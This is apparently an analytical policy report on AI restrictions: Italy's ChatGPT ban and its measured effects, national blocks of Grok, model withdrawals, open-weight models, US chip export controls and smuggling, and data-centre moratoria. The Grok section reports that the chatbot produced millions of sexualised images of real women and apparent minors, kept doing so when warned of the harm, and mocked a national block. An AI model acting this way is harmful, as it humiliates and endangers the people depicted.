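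Ireland's regulator has won concessions from AI developers without taking a service away from users. In 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause plans to train models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts, and Meta resumed almost a year later with better safeguards. It also took X to court for using Europeans' posts to train Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently. Ireland could leave the services available because it was acting against how the companies trained their models. Italy could only partly do the same, because some of its complaints concerned what ChatGPT was already telling people.

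### Did the ban halve programmers' output?

Programmers' output in Italy fell by about 50% in the first two business days after the ban, then recovered, according to *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023). The 50% drop is the most widely quoted finding about the ban. The paper studied more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and used difference-in-differences to compare users in Italy with users in Austria and France.

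Kreitmeir and Raschky measured output narrowly, by whether a user published a release, which is a finished version of a program for other people to download. On an average day about 2.4% of the users studied published one, and the ban lowered that by 1.2 percentage points. The effect appeared only among people who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. About 960 of the Italian users did, so the well-known 50% drop amounts to roughly 12 fewer people publishing a release each day. Broader measures of their activity, such as the amount of code they submitted, did not change significantly.

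A year later the same economists replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). They followed more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and looked at four working days on either side of the ban. They also separated users by experience, counting anyone who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later as less experienced. The main measure was now whether a user did any productive work on GitHub on a given day.

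| Users | Average share active on a given day | Estimated effect of the ban |
|---|---|---|
| All | 23.1% | +0.6 percentage points, not significant |
| Less experienced | 23.4% | +1.9 points, significant only at the 10% level |
| Experienced | 22.9% | −0.8 points, not significant |

Less experienced programmers seem to have done slightly better without ChatGPT. The rise in their activity is uncertain, because it is not significant after correcting for the large number of outcomes tested. The evidence on quality is stronger, because project owners accepted more of these programmers' proposed changes, and this result remained significant after the correction. Experienced users closed slightly fewer issues (reports of bugs or other tasks), but their output otherwise changed little.

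Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT gave beginners code whose faults they could not easily spot. They cite a study in which 52% of its answers to programming questions were wrong and readers overlooked the mistakes 39% of the time. ChatGPT could also have distracted beginners, or beginners may have worked longer. Kreitmeir and Raschky conclude that working hours don't explain their results, but their own measure of working time rose by about eight minutes a day among less experienced users, from an average of about 51 minutes.

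The 50% figure shouldn't be used alone, because it describes one rare event among some of the users, and the larger study found no overall fall in output. The later paper doesn't quite disprove the earlier one, because its main results no longer include a separate measure of releases. Users could have briefly delayed publishing finished software while their everyday work changed little.

Neither paper is a good guide to how much damage a ban would do today. When Italy banned ChatGPT, the chatbot was four months old and made many mistakes, whereas current models can do far more of a programmer's work. Italian programmers could also still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on OpenAI's technology. A ban that covered every such tool would presumably do more damage.

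#### How Italians got round it

Both papers found a jump in Google searches about VPNs. Kreitmeir and Raschky used a form of synthetic control, based on other European Union countries, to estimate what the search index would have been without the ban. On the first Monday of the ban, the actual index was 52 points higher than their estimate. The increase faded over the next three days. People may have stopped searching once they had found a way to reach ChatGPT, as Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest, or they may have lost interest.

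The index measures how popular a subject is compared with other searches in the same country, so a rise of 52 points doesn't show how many Italians were looking for a VPN. Use of a harder-to-block version of the Tor anonymity network rose by only about 9%. Many employers prohibit such tools on work devices, so people may have found it easier to keep using ChatGPT at home than at the office.

### What the ban did to Italian companies

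Investors seem to have reacted much more strongly than programmers. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) estimated how much of each industry's work ChatGPT could do or assist, then compared Italian companies with similar ones elsewhere in Europe. During the ban, Italian companies more exposed to ChatGPT lost around 9% of their stock market value relative to less exposed ones. Smaller and newer companies suffered most.

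The Italian stock market as a whole showed no significant change after the ban, so the 9% figure does not represent a market-wide loss. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that some large companies may have benefited because the ban held back smaller competitors that were using ChatGPT to catch up.

A 9% loss is surprisingly large for four weeks without a chatbot, even for the exposed companies. If investors value a company at 15 times its yearly profit, losing a whole month's profit should lower its value by only about 0.6%. Investors must have expected much longer-lasting harm, or something else was pushing these shares down.

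The exposed companies' performance after the ban does little to settle whether the ban caused their fall. They did not noticeably recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned. Bertomeu and colleagues think the ban may have made investors worry about future regulation in Italy. That is possible, but we would also expect no recovery if the fall had little to do with the ban. The researchers did check one alternative explanation, that these companies always do badly when Italy looks riskier, but the same pattern did not appear after a warning about the country's credit rating in August 2022.

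The evidence from financial analysts is more convincing. The journal version of *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared analysts based in Italy with foreign analysts who covered the same companies. During the ban, the analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts, and their reports showed fewer signs of AI-written text. Bad news about a company can't easily explain the difference, because both groups covered the same companies. The fall was larger among analysts whose earlier reports looked more like AI-assisted writing, which also suggests that losing ChatGPT was the cause.

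In *A cautionary tale* (Savat, 2023), Jeremy Bertomeu criticised the regulator for acting "without any consultation of affected parties or elected officials". The regulator did publish its reasons and a clear list of conditions, which should help people accept a rule, but it gave no advance notice. A warning with a 30-day deadline might have produced the same changes without a ban. The argument for acting at once was that ChatGPT had just exposed users' data and was open to children of any age.

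### Grok in Southeast Asia, January 2026

Grok has an account on X, where users can ask it to alter a photograph and it posts the result publicly. On 31 December 2025 Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Users then flooded Grok with requests, many of them to undress women and children in real photographs.

According to The New York Times (2026), Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine. At least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put the number of sexualised images at three million.

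Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, according to *Indonesia becomes first country to block xAI tool Grok* (Nangoy, 2026). Malaysia blocked it a day later, and the Philippines did so on 16 January. The dates and terms below come from *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) and *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (ContentAsia, 2026).

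| Country | Blocked | Restored | What X offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 10 January | About 1 February | A written commitment to improve the service and prevent abuse |
| Malaysia | 11 January | About 23 January | Extra safety measures, which the regulator did not specify |
| Philippines | 16 January | 21 January | An explanation and corrective measures, which officials said they had checked |

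ContentAsia reported that Indonesia had restored access by 26 January, but the government published its own statement only on 1 February and described the return as conditional.

#### How much the blocks could do

The blocks were easy to avoid. Users could still reach Grok through a VPN, and Grok's account called the Malaysian block "pretty lightweight" in a reply to a user, according to eWeek's *Grok AI Still Works in Indonesia and Malaysia Despite Ban*. It is unknown how many people used a VPN to reach Grok.

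A national block could not have protected people very well even if nobody had got round it. Malaysia's block stopped people there from asking Grok for images, but someone in another country could still ask it to undress a Malaysian woman. X stayed available in Malaysia, so her neighbours could see the result. In the formula for the harm that a block removes, *r* (the share of the harm that the block reaches) was therefore small from the start. The blocks could achieve much more by making X change Grok everywhere.

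#### Whether the images became rarer

Sexualised images became rarer on X. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that around half of 20,000 sampled images that Grok posted between 25 December and 1 January showed people in minimal clothing. By 13–14 January the share was below 10%.

The timing makes it hard to give the blocks much credit. X had restricted image generation to paying users on 9 January, the day before the first block (Fortune, 2026). It did not announce measures to stop Grok from undressing real people until 14 January, when the share had already fallen. The craze that Musk started may also have been fading on its own. Besides the Indonesian and Malaysian blocks, X faced pressure from many other governments, in what *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) describes as a global backlash.

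The improvement was also mostly limited to Grok's public posts. AI Forensics found that Grok's separate website and app could still make far more explicit images than the version on X, including full nudity. On 19 January, two days before the Philippines lifted its block, AI Forensics was still finding images of people who appeared to be minors. Reuters tested Grok after X announced its new measures and found that the public account was no longer posting sexualised images in large numbers. But the chatbot still made them on request, even when reporters warned it that the people pictured were vulnerable or would be humiliated.

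This is a form of displacement within one company's products. It still matters that the images no longer appear on the public account, because a picture posted under a woman's own photograph humiliates her in front of people she knows. But people can also share images they make privately.

Researchers told the magazine WIRED that by June Grok's new filters seemed to have reduced images that undress real people, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. But WIRED still found dozens of explicit images and videos of famous women on Grok's website. When it tried similar requests on ChatGPT, Claude and Meta's chatbot, all three refused.

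#### Promises compared with proof

Canada never blocked Grok, but in some ways it got firmer commitments. After a five-month investigation, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada concluded in *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (June 2026) that xAI had broken the law by releasing Grok without adequate safeguards, and had still not shown that its new ones worked.

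xAI refused to suspend its image generator while it gathered that proof. It did agree to quarterly progress reports and independent audits until the problem was solved, according to BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*. The commissioner had no power to force the company to do more. A regulator with both a power to block and a demand for audits would have had a stronger position than either Canada or Indonesia.

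By lifting their blocks, the Southeast Asian governments gave up their main source of pressure in return for promises that were hard to check. Brazil's court could easily check whether X had complied, but it is much harder to tell whether a chatbot will refuse harmful requests, because users keep finding new ways to phrase them. Lawsuits may now put more pressure on the company than the blocks did. Musk's SpaceX told potential investors in May that it had set aside $530 million for legal liabilities connected with Grok.

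The blocks seem to have done the three governments little political harm. They were short, other chatbots still worked, and people could still use X to talk to one another. The reason for them was also easy to understand, since few people would publicly defend digitally undressing strangers without their consent.

### When a company withdraws its own model

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users protested online, and OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

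The protests over GPT-4o's removal fit the definition of backlash well, even though no government was involved, because the removal itself caused the opposition. The protesters had a newer model in the same app, but they wanted the old one. Some had grown attached to GPT-4o's manner and used it for company as well as for work. Similarly, the women who had to switch brands under Miami's detergent ban resented the unfamiliar replacement. A replacement that scores better on tests may still be a poor substitute for people who valued something the tests don't measure.

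OpenAI could easily reverse its withdrawal of GPT-4o because it still had the model, and restoring access cost much less than losing subscribers. A government that had banned GPT-4o for safety reasons would have found it harder to back down without losing authority. OpenAI's reversal also gave users several more months to get used to the newer models before GPT-4o was retired.

In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, before the public had used it. Since most people had no habits or past conversations tied to the model, there was little reason to expect protests like those over GPT-4o. People who lose out from such a decision may not know what they are missing. That makes the restriction easier to keep, but it also deprives the company or government of useful feedback, because few people will complain if it withholds something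 valuable for too long.

### Foreign chatbots in China and Russia

Some countries have never had normal access to ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky's 2024 paper lists China, Eritrea, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the countries where it was not accessible. A country can appear on such a list because its government blocks the chatbot, because the company refuses to serve the country, or both. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China or Russia, so users there could still have trouble getting an account even if their governments lifted any blocks.

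These restrictions should provoke less opposition than Italy's did, because most people never had the service and so never came to depend on it. The students in Beijing who ignored free access to foreign news were in a similar position. China also has strong domestic chatbots, so foreign ones are easier to do without. The Chinese government can require domestic companies to censor their chatbots' answers, so the block achieves its purpose when users switch to a domestic chatbot. In Italy or Malaysia, users who switched to another chatbot might have encountered the same problem that led to the restriction.

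### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

OpenAI could remove GPT-4o and xAI could change Grok because the models run on servers the companies control. The developer of an open-weight model can delete the files from its website and stop supporting the model, but it can't remove or change copies that people have already downloaded. Those copies also keep the faults the model had at release unless the people running them install a safety update that corrects those faults.

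Whether a model's continued availability defeats a ban depends on the harm the ban is meant to prevent. Italy has also banned the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, and Cross-Border Data Forum reports that the ban was still in force in March 2026. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, so Italians can run them without using its app. But the regulator was concerned about how the company handles personal data, and a copy running on an Italian company's own server need not send any data to DeepSeek. The ban can therefore prevent much of the harm that concerned the regulator, even though people can still use the model.

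The sexualised images are a much harder case. Someone who runs an open-weight image model at home can remove its safeguards, and no regulator can order a company to put them back. Blocking Grok or improving its filters would still stop many other people, because running a model takes more effort than replying to a post on X, and Ukrainians used VKontakte much less once it took a little more effort to reach.

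The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, so most people use them through companies that run them as online services. A government can order those companies to stop, which would end most casual use but leave the models with criminals, foreign governments and others who have the money and a strong reason to keep them.

As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are some months behind the strongest closed ones. This gap limits how long a company can keep a dangerous ability out of circulation by restricting its own model. Suppose open-weight models are eight months behind. If a company withholds a new hacking ability for a year, people will be able to get something similar elsewhere for the last four months. The restriction still gives software companies eight months to fix the weaknesses the model can find, which may be its main benefit. To keep the ability out of circulation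 for longer, governments would have to restrict the developers of open-weight models too, before they publish their models.

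## Limits on computing power: chip exports and data centres

Computing power is tempting to restrict because training a new open-weight model takes thousands of advanced chips, which are much harder to copy than the model itself. Once people have copied the model, nobody can recall it. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the world's AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and three companies make nearly all the fast memory they need. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that five American companies held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

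Large data centres are also hard to hide, because they fill enormous buildings and can use as much electricity as a city. Investigators can therefore check a buyer's claims about where its servers are. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes a Bangkok company that reportedly received at least $2.5 billion worth of AI servers. These would have needed more than 100 megawatts of capacity. All of Thailand's data centres together have only a few hundred, so many of the servers had probably gone elsewhere.

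The US government limits chip sales to China against the wishes of the companies that sell them. American towns and states have paused data centres because residents asked them to, usually out of concern about electricity bills, water or noise.

### The rules on chip sales since 2022

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, began requiring licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. Nvidia responded with slightly weaker chips that stayed within the limits. BIS tightened the limits a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20.

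| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Sales to China of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment need a licence |
| October 2023 | The limits extend to the weaker chips Nvidia had designed for China |
| December 2024 | BIS restricts high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule sets up a worldwide licensing system |
| April 2025 | H20 sales need a licence, which stops them |
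| May 2025 | The Trump administration says it won't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | The government agrees to let H20 sales resume |
| December 2025 | Trump allows sales of the H200, a much stronger chip |
| January 2026 | BIS puts the H200 policy into its rules |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts renting chips to Chinese companies, and Nvidia stops selling H200s in China |

The AI Diffusion Rule shows why any judgement of how long a restriction lasted has to consider whether it was enforced. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the government decided not to enforce the rule after protests from industry and allied countries. Most of it remained in the regulations until November 2026, although companies had known for 18 months that they could ignore it.

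The H200 policy was an odd compromise that allowed sales to China under restrictions. The January rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), required BIS to review sales case by case. Forkast lists conditions such as independent laboratory tests and a cap on shipments. Nvidia's chips also passed through the United States on their way to China so that the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

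Few H200s reached China. In July 2026 BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived in mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). By then the Chinese government was the main obstacle. In August it began approving deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent, but James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that each company had to keep most of its US allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November, when Nvidia gave up on the sales.

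#### The rule on rented chips

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced Nvidia chip could usually rent one in another country. BIS had confirmed in May that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies needed a licence to acquire the chips, according to the law-firm note *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). But a Malaysian or Singaporean company could still buy chips and sell time on them to Alibaba. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that BIS was studying these rentals by August, after the Chinese company Moonshot released its powerful open-weight model Kimi K3.

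The new rule took effect on 19 November. Suppliers need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is 12 million units on BIS's own scale. An H100, Nvidia's main AI chip of 2023, scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, far fewer than the tens of thousands of chips that companies use to train leading models.

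Suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the buyer is a qualifying American company. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

As of early December, the rule seems to be having an effect before those 90 days are up. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites reports that Nvidia has told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that data centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. It also points out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres inside the United States and use them from abroad.

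### How many chips Chinese companies get anyway

Researchers usually measure smuggling in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power. In an early estimate, the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at about 140,000, though it thought the number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The 660,000 figure would be about a third of China's AI computing power. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. Both estimates drew on the CNAS model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

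Epoch AI approached the number from both ends of the trade:

- It added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists said had gone missing outside China, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then assumed that roughly a quarter of smuggling comes to light, and made deductions for false allegations and for chips that never reached China. The result was about 530,000.
- It took the number of sellers that reporters had found inside China and multiplied it by the number of chips each might sell in a year. After an allowance for companies that smuggle chips for their own use, the result was about 700,000.

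The detection rate is the weakest part of the calculation. Epoch AI based it partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, and considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible. Two cases also make up about 90% of the documented chips, and no court has ruled on either.

#### The main cases

The largest case involves the American server maker Super Micro. In March 2026 prosecutors charged one of its co-founders with smuggling AI servers to China. They say employees sent $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, which passed them on through brokers. The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth to China, all in April and May 2025.

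Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents chips to Chinese customers, is the other big case. It bought at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia's auditors at first couldn't find about 50,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had located "substantially" all of the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. If Nvidia is right, Epoch AI's documented total falls from 282,000 to about 171,000, though the model already included the possibility that none of Megaspeed's chips had reached China.

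Smaller smuggling cases are sometimes better established. According to a plea deal, Hao Global sent 1,776 H100s that prosecutors believe reached China. In Singapore, the chief executive of Aperia, one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in the region, has pleaded not guilty to running a smuggling operation. Prosecutors can do little about the buyers, because selling the chips inside China doesn't break Chinese law.

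#### Trade records and rented chips

Trade statistics offer a separate way to estimate chip smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion in smuggled chips. Trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, and the category includes ordinary servers. But Nanos and colleagues argue that many of the machines must be AI servers, because their average price in 2026 was between $350,000 and $450,000.

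They believe that restricted Nvidia chips that together need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that would be roughly a million H100s. This is above Epoch AI's middle estimate but within its range, and it covers most of another year.

Chinese companies get around chip export controls by renting chips abroad as well as by smuggling them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that they can use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (between 1.8 and 4.8 million), including chips rented abroad. Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. The renting was mostly legal, so stricter policing of smugglers would not have affected it.

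### Did the controls slow Chinese AI?

The controls were meant to limit the computing power that Chinese companies could use for advanced AI, and to preserve America's lead. China is far behind in computing power but much closer in the quality of its models.

| Measure | How China compares |
|---|---|
| AI computing power acquired since 2022 | About 10% of the world total, compared with 72% in the United States |
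| Computing power of the chips Huawei makes in 2026 | Less than 4% of Nvidia's |
| Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia | About 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest |
| AI revenue of six leading Chinese companies | About 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined |
| Best models | Roughly three to nine months behind |

Estimates of how far Chinese models lag vary because they measure different things. A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind (Tom's Hardware, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*). Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched an American model's level within 93 days but is 11 or 12 points behind the best closed models on another index (EconoTimes, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*). In July, analysts thought Kimi K3 might narrow the gap to weeks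 (Shen, 2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) discussed a gap of up to nine months.

#### The case that controls slowed Chinese labs

Black-market prices are good evidence that Chinese companies are short of chips. One trader bought about 2,000 chips for $50 million and sold them for $103 million. Another made 28% on a $180 million deal. Buyers would not pay such premiums for chips they could easily replace with domestic ones.

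Chinese companies also had the money to buy far more. They imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, a chip that Nvidia had deliberately weakened, between its launch in 2024 and the ban in April 2025. The think tank IFP, which opposes selling China better chips, estimated that the United States would gain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 if it banned all exports and nobody smuggled any chips. If it sold China the B30A, a proposed chip based on Nvidia's newer Blackwell design, it would gain less than four times as much. The first figure is unrealistic because so many chips are smuggled, but the comparison shows how large legal sales could be.

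On this view, Chinese models are close to American ones partly because the controls leaked. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate China's own chips, talent and data from what its companies get from the United States, including smuggled chips and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers in China, according to financing documents that Grunewald cites, though the company disputes them.

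DeepSeek's cheap and capable model surprised Western investors in January 2025, but it is weaker evidence against the export controls than it first seemed. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, the investment fund behind DeepSeek had built up a large stock of chips early on, and only four other Chinese companies had as many.

#### The case that controls sped up Chinese chipmaking

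Before the controls, Chinese AI companies had little reason to buy Huawei chips, because Nvidia's were faster and had better software. The restrictions gave Huawei many customers who had no other supplier. Those customers now pay for its research, find faults in its software and adapt their models to its chips. DeepSeek's V4, for instance, ran on both Nvidia and Huawei chips from the day of its release.

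Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout* reports, citing the Financial Times, that Chinese companies should sell about $21 billion of AI chips in China this year. Morgan Stanley expects them to supply 86% of a $67 billion market in 2030, according to the same report. If that happens, the United States will have lost both those sales and its power to threaten to cut off China's chip supply.

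A large share of the Chinese market can still amount to a small supply of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, with the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s. That is about 4% of Nvidia's output, which is equivalent to 23 million H100s. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also put the figure at about 4%, even though it assumed that Huawei would make two million chips.

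Huawei's main shortage is memory. Its leading chip in 2025 used South Korean memory and TSMC processors, and Huawei has been using up its stockpiles. With only Chinese memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. BIS extended the restrictions on memory and chipmaking equipment in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). These restrictions therefore limit how quickly Huawei can meet the demand that the limits on chip sales created.

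Both arguments can be right about different periods. Chinese labs have clearly had less computing power than they would have bought without export controls, while Chinese chipmakers have gained customers whose money may matter more in the 2030s. China's government was trying to replace foreign chips long before 2022, so some of Huawei's growth would have happened anyway. The effect on Chinese models is the least certain, because nobody can observe what the labs would have built with unlimited chips.

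If rented chips were important to Chinese labs, the November rule should cause their models to fall further behind during 2027. But American companies are trying to stop distillation at the same time, so it will be hard to tell which measure caused any change.

### Backlash from governments and sellers

Hardly anyone outside the industry has protested against restrictions on chip exports. Opposition has come from companies with billions of dollars at stake and from the Chinese government.

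Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied against the controls for years and called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country". In 2025 he said that China was very close behind the United States, which would make the controls look futile. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, agreed that Chinese hardware was improving but argued that major bottlenecks remained.

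The lobbying worked for a while. Huang helped arrange the H200 deal with Trump, and Kessler then pressed BIS staff to approve the sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. It became much less effective in November 2026, when Huang stepped down over an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Huang was back in the job by 4 December, but the new rule remained.

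That rule also exposed a dispute within the government. BIS normally writes its own rules, but its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credited the Treasury and the National Security Council. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* quotes a former State Department official who took this as a sign that the Commerce Department had resisted the rule "to the bitter end". As with the TikTok law, enforcement has depended heavily on which officials have the president's attention.

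#### China's response

China's government has discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chips that the United States allows. After H20 sales became legal again in July 2025, Chinese regulators questioned the chip's security and restricted imports. They later did much the same with the H200. This gave Huawei a protected market, and Nvidia gained much less business from the relaxed American rules than it had hoped.

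Control over minerals has given China more direct leverage. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, one day after BIS announced the new limits on memory and equipment. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions to companies at least half-owned by blacklisted businesses. Ten days later China announced much wider controls on rare earths, a group of metals that carmakers, arms manufacturers and chip companies need.

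Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a truce at the end of October 2025. China suspended the new rare earth controls, and BIS suspended its ownership rule until 9 November 2026 (*One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2025). Retaliation therefore got an American restriction suspended within six weeks, though the truce also covered tariffs and other disputes. The main limits on AI chips stayed in force.

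In October 2026 China proposed export controls of its own on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. Companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licences. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, as ChinaTalk reports in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

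The draft may not be backlash. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would remain free to export. The proposal also came a month before the American rule on rented chips, so it can't be a response to it. But the draft gives China a system it could tighten later, much as it did with rare earths.

### Data centre moratoria in the United States

A data centre moratorium is a temporary halt to new permits or construction. In August 2025 the city of St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year moratorium after residents objected to a large project near the wells that supply their drinking water. Several Georgia counties also paused applications that year.

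States followed in 2026. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium in April, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, partly because it did not exempt a project at a former paper mill in a town that needed the jobs. In New York, Democratic leaders of the Assembly said the state had to step in after hearing from local governments and residents (Roy 2026, *Legislature moves ahead on plan to slow data centers*). On 4 June the legislature passed a 12-month freeze on permits, which would be the country's first statewide moratorium (Dalban 2026, *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium*). The bill also contained measures to protect households (French 2026, *New York lawmakers pass first-in-nation data center moratorium*).

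Long and Webb (2026) report in *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* that by mid-July New York had a one-year data centre moratorium under Governor Kathy Hochul, and that the industry feared Democrats elsewhere would copy it. Some lawmakers want to go further. According to *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (2026), a bill with strict rules for data centres was on its way to Hochul in early December, with support from environmental groups and many upstate residents.

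#### Reasons, polls and votes

Higher electricity bills are probably the most widespread complaint about data centres. The independent monitor for PJM, which runs the power grid in all or part of 13 eastern states, calculated that data centres added $9.3 billion to the cost of securing enough generating capacity for 2025–26, which customers pay through their bills. But data centres don't always make electricity more expensive. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that states where demand grew fastest between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price rises, because more customers shared the fixed costs of the grid.

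Residents also worry about water for cooling, noise from fans and generators, and the loss of farmland. Developers promise tax revenue and construction work, but a finished data centre employs few people for its size, which weakens the usual argument for accepting a large industrial site.

A poll by the news site Heatmap in September 2025 found that 44% of Americans would welcome a data centre nearby, slightly more than would oppose one. In March 2026, Gallup found that about seven in ten opposed AI data centres in their area. Opinion may have turned sharply in those six months, but Gallup asked specifically about AI data centres, which probably explains some of the difference.

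In November 2025, Georgia voters elected two Democrats to the commission that regulates the state's electricity prices, after a campaign about rising bills and data centres. Democrats had not won a statewide race for a state office there since 2006. The vote was clearly a protest against higher bills, but it doesn't show how many people wanted to stop data centres.

#### Projects stopped, delayed and moved

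Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, counted $64 billion in data centre projects that local opposition blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $98 billion in the following three months. These totals use the developers' announced budgets and include projects that later went ahead, so they overstate how much construction opponents prevented.

A data centre project can survive a local defeat. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of Project Blue, a large data centre, largely because of how much water and power it would use. The developer switched to a cooling system that uses much less water and continued outside the city's control. The switch helped people who wanted to save water, but the region will still have the data centre.

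Both developers and residents have sued local governments over data centres. In Saline Township, Michigan, the board rejected a data centre in September 2025, and the developer and landowners sued. The small township settled within weeks, and the site is now part of a huge project for OpenAI and Oracle. In Prince William County, Virginia, residents sued, and a judge cancelled the zoning for one of the largest data centre complexes ever planned because the county had not given the public proper notice before its vote.

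### What public support means for AI restrictions

Public demand makes data-centre moratoria much easier to adopt than chip controls, but most of these moratoria have little to do with the risks of AI. If a developer leaves New York for Texas, the moratorium has worked for New Yorkers, who avoid the noise and the demand on their grid. But it has done almost nothing to slow AI development, because a model trained in Texas has the same abilities.

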